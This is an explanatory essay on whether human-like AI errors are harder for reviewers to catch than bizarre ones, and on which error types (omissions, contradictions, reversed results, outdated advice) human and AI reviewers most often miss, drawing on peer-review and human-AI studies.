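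## Are human-like errors harder to catch than errors no person would make?

Human-like errors are probably harder to recognise, but errors no person would make may be more likely to be missed because nobody looks for them. To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the faulty passage and then recognise that it is wrong. Each side in the dispute over which errors are more dangerous mainly addresses one of these steps. No published experiment seems to have measured both steps for both kinds of error.

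### The two arguments

People who worry most about human-like errors focus on whether a reviewer will notice them. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, and convincing false answers are the real trouble. Such answers often fit what reviewers already believe. Advice to put glue on pizza, by contrast, contradicts something almost everyone knows, so even a tired reviewer should notice it.

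Schneier and Sanders argue the opposite in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, that errors no person would make are harder to catch. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. These safeguards work because people know roughly when and where other people make mistakes. Someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others. They argue that a model's mistakes don't follow such patterns, so a model that is right about what makes a product profitable may still be wrong about what money is.

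Reviewers can find errors with fewer checks when the errors are clustered. Suppose a report has 100 passages, ten on each of ten topics, and 10 of the passages are wrong. If all 10 errors are on one topic, a reviewer can check one passage per topic to find the bad topic, then check its other nine passages, and so find every error in 19 checks. If the errors are scattered at random, 19 checks will find about 2 of them, even if the reviewer recognises every error on sight.

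### Looking and recognising

Suppose a model drafts a leaflet for people who use insulin. The reviewer checks the dosing instructions line by line but only skims the storage advice, which seems too simple to get wrong. The table gives an example of each kind of error in the dosing instructions and in the storage advice.

| | Doses (checked closely) | Storage (skimmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like error | Repeats a dosing rule from a guideline that has since changed | Tells patients to keep spare insulin in the freezer |
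| Non-human-like error | Tells patients to inject the test strips | Tells patients to keep spare insulin in the oven |

The reviewer will catch the error about test strips. The old dosing rule may get through despite the close check if the reviewer once learned the same rule. Both storage errors may get through because the reviewer barely reads that part, although freezing and heat both ruin insulin and anyone who read the sentence about the oven would see the problem. The NeurIPS paper that cited an author called "Firstname Lastname" was probably a real case of an obvious error getting through because reviewers barely read that part.

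The chance that a reviewer catches an error is the chance that they examine it multiplied by the chance that they recognise it once examined. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reviewer examines 90% of difficult passages and 30% of easy ones, and recognises 40% of human-like errors and 95% of non-human-like ones. If human-like errors occur only in difficult passages, the reviewer catches 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of them.

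If non-human-like errors can occur anywhere, either argument can be right, depending on how much of the text is easy. When half of it is easy, the reviewer examines 60% of these errors and catches 57%. When 90% is easy, the reviewer examines only 36% and catches 34%, slightly less than for human-like errors.

### How scattered are models' errors?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. The newest models were 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail.

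The models were clearly less accurate on items that people find harder, so a reviewer who concentrated on those items would have found more errors. But the models also failed on some very easy items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest items right. The one exception was GPT-4's almost perfect accuracy on the easier science questions.

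All of these models are obsolete, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures by other models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but examples alone can't show how common the failures were. Current models probably make far fewer mistakes on easy items, though reviewers may grow more complacent as such mistakes become rarer.

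Other tests partly support each side. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, errors clustered in questions that needed probability calculations or involved scientific knowledge that was changing. On the hardest questions, different models made identical errors. A geneticist might well think to check such answers.

In *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment*, researchers ran twelve models on the same task three times, and several that were flawless on one run failed completely on another. Someone who had seen only a good run would have had no warning. Failure to complete a task is at least easy to notice, unlike a wrong answer.

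### Do reviewers know where to look?

A reviewer could make up for odd errors by learning where a model tends to fail, but people are bad at guessing this. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used performance on one task to predict performance on another. They predicted a person's performance well but a language model's poorly. In related work, people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for models.

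People can learn from experience where a model fails if its errors follow a simple pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a game with a simulated AI called Marvin, which judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, players could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, so the game tested only whether they knew when to check.

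When Marvin made mistakes on only one type of object, such as small circles, players gradually learned to check that type and accept the rest. When Marvin also got 15% of all other objects wrong, players hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting a verdict on those other objects earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players lost little by checking everything. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of players, so people in general may learn even simple patterns more slowly than these players did.

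Scattered errors made it harder for players to know when to check, as Schneier and Sanders would expect. But players learned to expect failures on small circles because they were regular, even though those failures weren't human-like either.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a similar result from a battle game in which researchers planted faults in the AI. One fault made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. No human player would fail this way, but players who understood the fault could work around it by luring the enemy out of that corner.

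Seeing one bizarre error might also make reviewers check the rest more carefully. Research cited in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that people tend to distrust image-recognition systems that fail on easy-looking pictures.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested a related idea with 577 people and an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each person first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents.

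Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid slightly less than those who had seen errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.161). Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

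The experiment measured how much people relied on the tool, not whether they could detect its errors, since the interface showed them each failure. The errors also followed a clear pattern that people could learn, so the experiment didn't test scattered errors. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which errors occur at random or depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. If their result carries over to reviewing, a reviewer who spotted the advice about the oven would not check the doses any more carefully than one who spotted an ordinary slip.

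### Do reviewers recognise the errors they examine?

Zhou and colleagues also asked people recruited online to judge whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on items they could tell were hard. They caught errors reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Futurism reports that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers, which may include correct answers they rejected.

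The difficulty of checking an answer seems to explain much of this. Anyone can see that "fee" uses the letters of "efe", but few people know offhand which is the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain. If a model names the wrong city, most people won't notice, whether or not a person would have made the same mistake.

The study also can't show whether human-like errors are harder to recognise, because it sorted items by difficulty and not by whether the wrong answers resembled human mistakes. It gives 3913 + 92 as an example of an easy item. A model could answer 3,905, which someone might write after forgetting to carry a 1, or 17, which doesn't look like a person's mistake, and both would count as errors on an easy item.

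Research on translation comes closer to a direct comparison. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated a 2014 experiment in which students corrected a machine translation. The source text was the same, but the translation came from Google's newer neural system, which translates more like a person. Students corrected a smaller share of the errors than in 2014, although the work felt about equally demanding. Yamada suggests the correction rate may have fallen because the newer system makes human-like errors.

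That fits the view that human-like errors are harder to recognise, but there are other explanations. The newer system may have removed the easy errors and left the difficult ones, and the two groups of students may have differed in ability.

Models can make errors that look human when asked. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had five models write faulty programs for 37 beginners' exercises. Two of the researchers then judged 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 205 by real students, without knowing which were which. They took 164 of Claude's programs (83.7%) for student work. They also rated Claude's errors more plausible than the students', at 4.27 against 3.78 out of 5.

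Claude's errors may have seemed so typical because it was told to make exactly one mistake per program, and because errors that reflected a single recognisable misconception scored higher on the rating scale. By contrast, in 28% of the students' programs the fault didn't fit any of the named categories, often because there were several faults at once or the whole approach was wrong.

This doesn't show that Claude's accidental errors look human, because the prompt told it to imitate students. The two researchers called 84% of Claude's programs human, but the study doesn't report how often they said the same of real students' programs, so we can't know whether they could tell the two groups apart. They also knew that every program contained an error, so they never had to detect one.

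Not all the other models imitated students as well. Turning one of Claude's programs into the most similar student program would take an average of 16 to 25 structural changes, depending on the prompt, compared with 81 to 101 for GPT-5's.

### An experiment that would settle the question

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. No published experiment seems to have varied how human-like an error is while keeping its severity and the effort of checking it the same. Researchers have compared equally accurate decision aids that erred where people tend to err, where people tend to be right, or at random. But they studied how people take advice. In that design, the human-like errors also fall on the cases people find hardest to judge, so any difference in how often people caught them could come from the difficulty of the cases.

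A better design would use pairs of errors like storing insulin in the freezer and storing it in the oven. Both mistakes would ruin the insulin, and the same sentence in the manufacturer's instructions would expose either one. Researchers could write many such pairs and confirm with a separate group that people find one version plausible and the other absurd. They would plant errors in passages that reviewers expect to be easy and in passages that reviewers expect to be difficult. Each reviewer would see only one version of a pair, and most documents would contain no errors, since people search harder when they know errors are common. The reviewers should know the subject and have a realistic amount of time.

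If reviewers had to click to open each passage, the researchers could record which passages the reviewers read and whether they consulted the source. This would separate errors that reviewers never examined from those they examined and accepted. The error-free documents would show how often reviewers reject true statements that look odd. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60%, the researchers would need about 95 judgements for each of the four combinations, and more if each reviewer supplied several.

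If plausibility matters most, reviewers should miss the freezer error much more often than the oven error in both easy and difficult passages. If attention matters most, they should miss the two errors about equally often in easy passages and catch many more of both in difficult ones.

### Should developers make models' mistakes more human-like?

Schneier and Sanders suggest two lines of research. One is to develop new checks that suit models, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a repetition that would annoy a person. The other is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, so that safeguards designed for human mistakes would work better on them. Training could, for example, penalise mistakes more heavily when people find them harder to understand.

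Whether this would help reviewers depends on whether training changes where errors occur or what they look like. Zhou and colleagues want models to fail mainly on items that people expect to be hard, so that people can rely on the answers to easy ones. They also want training to discourage errors that reviewers would accept as correct. Neither change makes wrong answers look more plausible. A penalty for unintelligible mistakes could, because a model would learn to avoid the advice about the oven but not the advice about the freezer. Training on human approval may have a similar effect if raters mark down only the errors they notice.

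Users are better off if the penalty removes bizarre errors without replacing them. If plausible errors take their place, reviewers have to examine many more errors to catch the same number. In the earlier example, where 90% of the text was easy, the reviewer caught 34% of non-human-like errors. If those errors became human-like, the reviewer would recognise only 40% of the ones examined, and would have to examine 86% of them to catch 34% again. If the reviewer's reading habits didn't change, more than nine in ten of the errors would have to move to the difficult passages for this to happen.

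Anthis and colleagues point out that more human-like models could also be less useful as partners, because they may know only what their users already know.

Errors don't have to be human-like to be predictable. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a slightly less accurate AI can be the better choice if its errors follow a clearer pattern. A clear pattern is much harder to arrange for a language model that answers questions on every subject than for a system as narrow as Marvin.

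A more modest goal is a model that declines to answer questions it would probably get wrong, which would show reviewers where to look without making its wrong answers more convincing. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested were much more likely to be wrong on hard items than on easy ones, but in most cases they were hardly more likely to decline to answer.

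## Which kinds of error are least likely to be caught by human review?

Reviewers are probably least likely to catch an error when nothing in the text makes them doubt it and the evidence against it is outside the text. Shared misconceptions, outdated advice and invented details fit this description. So do omissions, since a missing sentence gives the reader nothing to question. The evidence that reviewers miss these errors is good for omissions and mostly indirect for the other three.

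Experiments with planted errors give the most direct evidence. Most used scientific papers written by people, so their results may not apply exactly to text written by a model.

### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998, Godlee and colleagues sent a paper with eight planted weaknesses to 420 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

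Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% of the major errors. Training some reviewers during the study made little difference.

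Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Every course on clinical trials covers this flaw, so reviewers know to look for it. Schroter and colleagues especially warn editors about errors concerning a study's context, which a reviewer often can't judge from the paper alone.

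Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection reported even fewer.

Reviewers also miss conclusions that don't follow from the results. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious paper did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions. Students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions at a similar rate in two of the three experiments from 1983.

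### Errors in drafts written by a model

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with AI-written replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

The medical reference service Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately correct the errors. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

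If 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, the miss rate was 65% to 75%, similar to that of the *BMJ* reviewers, and in roughly 30% of cases a physician edited the draft but left the error in. These physicians had read at least part of the draft, so many of the false acceptances can't have come from sending replies unread. The study included only four errors, too few to show which kinds are hardest to catch.

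*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) suggests why people who do read a wrong answer may still accept it. In the study, people evaluated several models' answers over three rounds and often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted answers that were well written but wrong. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so they can't show that the denser material alone caused this. A physician who improves the tone of a reply but overlooks a medical error in it may be making the same mistake as these evaluators.

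### Missing information

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, studied real omissions in 119 reports of clinical trials. Experienced researchers first identified where each manuscript lacked essential information, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments or what harms occurred. The journals' own reviewers had commented on only 20% of these gaps. A gap counted as caught if any of a paper's reviewers mentioned it, so a single reviewer would have caught fewer.

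The study also looked for switched outcomes, where a paper's main result is not the one its researchers had said in advance they would measure. A reviewer can discover a switch only by comparing the paper with a public register of trials. The journals' reviewers caught 11% of these switches.

The team then gave the same manuscripts to 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each assessed one manuscript using an online checklist of what the paper should report, with instructions to compare the paper with the register. They caught 86% of the gaps and 61% of the switched outcomes. They also wrongly flagged 39% of the adequately reported items, compared with 23% in ordinary review.

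The novices did better because they had a checklist of what should be there. Without one, a reader has to think of the missing information unprompted, as with the advice on living with a permanent colostomy.

### Reversed results

Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, reversed the results in abstracts and left everything else unchanged. Neuroscientists choosing between the two versions picked the original 63.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for language models.

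Guessing would give 50% accuracy. If the experts guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for only about 27% of the abstracts, compared with about 63% for the models. Ordinary review would probably catch even fewer reversals, because a reviewer normally sees one version and has no reason to suspect that another exists.

A reversed result is easier to catch in a full paper, because the reviewer can check the text against the tables. An abstract or a short summary from a model may contain nothing that conflicts with it, and the reviewer then has to know the research or look up the original.

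### Contradictions and impossible numbers

Readers miss most contradictions in a text even when it contains all the information needed to find them. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure that contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that can't both be true. One was the claim that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a particular problem, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group.

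The researchers asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. These readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies; 62% found none, and 82% missed even the most obvious one.

Reviewers can miss even an absurd error when they have to infer it from other figures. Nobody noticed that the numbers in one report implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart-failure scale that runs from 1 to 4, because the report didn't state that score outright.

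People missed contradictions partly because they weren't looking for them, although the researchers had asked them to. Only 30% later said they had searched both main tables for contradictions. Many had been reading for the findings or comparing the two groups of patients.

People who practise this kind of checking can do much better. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports and a senior scientist reviewed their findings. Judging by the paper's counts, each of the three found about 46% of the 479 discrepancies on average. They spent a median of 23 minutes per report, compared with 20 minutes for Cole and colleagues' readers, so extra time is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the 479 excludes any discrepancy that all four scientists missed, so the true share could be lower, and the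 two studies used different reports.

### Errors in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (December 2025) used GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 papers that had already passed human review at two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or inconsistent numbers, and ignored matters of judgement such as novelty. A second copy rechecked the list and removed false alarms.

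The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Of the reported mistakes, 54.0% were in mathematics and formulas, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables and figures, and 5.3% in cross-references. The researchers examined 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They judged 86 of these serious enough to affect the results or mislead readers.

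The checker also found 60% of 90 errors the researchers had planted in their own papers. If that rate and the 83.2% hold for all 2,500 papers, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because the planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

Some of the mistakes were contradictions within a paper, such as 500 steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others could be caught only with outside knowledge. For example, one paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct figure in training. A reviewer who didn't know the dataset would have had no reason to question either number.

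Another paper assumed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices must also be positive semidefinite (a property loosely like being non-negative). The equivalent rule holds for ordinary numbers but not for matrices in general. A reviewer who makes the same assumption will accept the step, though the audit can't show whether that happened here.

Reviewers may not have seen all of these mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) points out that the public copy of an accepted conference paper is usually the final version, not the one reviewers read. Authors may have introduced some errors while revising. Reviewers may also have noticed small slips and decided not to mention them.

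The audit is also a poor way to count errors that people and models share. GPT-5 can report only the mistakes it recognises, so the total would omit errors caused by a false belief that the model shares with a paper's authors and reviewers.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors?

AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models easily caught the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30.

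Together, the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them omissions. In one of the seven, Litvak had removed the details of the researchers' advance plan and the statement that they had reported everything they measured. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

The test didn't measure false alarms, which could be numerous. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, though some of the other comments may have been about real problems in the original papers. Litvak also checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

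Alharbi tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, on 145 errors planted in 55 conference submissions. The models caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, even though the correct trend still appeared elsewhere in the paper. Pixtral did best on invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant when the p-value was 0.08, and caught about two thirds of them. These are textbook flaws, like the biased randomisation that the *BMJ* reviewers caught most often.

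Results like these soon go out of date and vary widely between systems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest planted errors in at least one field. Two open-weight models built for reviewing machine-learning papers caught fewer than 3% of all the planted errors.

People and AI reviewers seem to differ most in how well they catch contradictions. Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker found 61.9% of the errors planted in tables and figures, while Cole and colleagues' human readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies in theirs. The two studies used different papers and errors, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, adding an AI check to human review would probably help more with contradictions than with omissions, which people and AI reviewers both tend to miss.

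### Types of error compared

The detection figures in this table come from very different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. Four rows are inferences because no experiment here measured how often reviewers catch those types of error.

| Type of error | Does anything prompt doubt? | What does a check take? | Best detection figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misconception | No | Often a quick search, if anyone thinks of it | None; 7% of British teachers in one survey did not believe in learning styles | **Inference** from surveys of beliefs |
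| Weak argument for a believable conclusion | Rarely | Careful thought about the evidence given | 32% of reviewers noticed unsupported conclusions | Moderate: one fictitious paper, plus tests on students |
| Fabricated but expected detail | Rarely | About a minute for a reference, longer for a quotation | None | **Inference** from known cases |
| Outdated advice | Not if the reviewer learned the same advice | Finding the current guideline | None | **Inference** from tests of models and surveys of trainees |
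| Omission | No, unless the reviewer has a checklist | Comparing the text with a list of what it should contain | 20% in ordinary review, 86% with a checklist | Strong: real omissions in 119 manuscripts |
| Reversed result | Only if it conflicts with the rest of the text or with what the reviewer knows | The original source or data, if the text is consistent | 63.4% when choosing between two versions, compared with 50% by guessing | Moderate: reviewers normally see only one version |
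| Internal contradiction | Only if the reader compares the two places | Arithmetic or comparison, using only the text | 5% for ordinary readers, about 46% for practised ones | Fairly strong for ordinary readers, but from a single report |
| Absurd error | Yes, if the text states it outright | Almost nothing | None for errors stated outright | **Inference** from common sense |

### Why some errors survive

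Reviewers are least likely to catch errors that can only be found by checking an outside source and that give them no reason to check. A teacher who holds a false belief about learning styles could look it up in a minute but won't think to. A doctor who reads a dosing rule from an old guideline won't think to check it either. An invented reference is just as easy to check, but reviewers usually let it through because it looks like a real one.

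Readers can miss a contradiction even when the evidence for it is on the page. A paper with a few dozen numbers allows hundreds of comparisons, and a reader makes only those that seem worthwhile. For example, a reader is unlikely to notice a problem with the figure of 18.1% without trying to convert it into a number of patients.

The checklist experiment helps distinguish errors missed because nothing prompted reviewers to look from errors missed because checking takes effort. Junior researchers with the checklist knew what to look for but still had to read the manuscript and open the register. Detection rose from 20% to 86% for gaps and from 11% to 61% for switched outcomes, so the lack of a prompt was probably the larger obstacle. They still caught fewer switched outcomes than gaps, perhaps because comparing a paper with a register takes more work than reading the paper.

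A checklist can only include problems that its writers know about, and planted-error experiments have the same limitation. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, distinguishes errors in a study from errors in the beliefs behind it. Most of the experiments planted the first kind, which statistical analysis can detect. Researchers can plant a misconception that their reviewers hold, but only if they know it is false themselves. If a whole field holds a false belief, the experiments won't include it and reviewers won't catch it.
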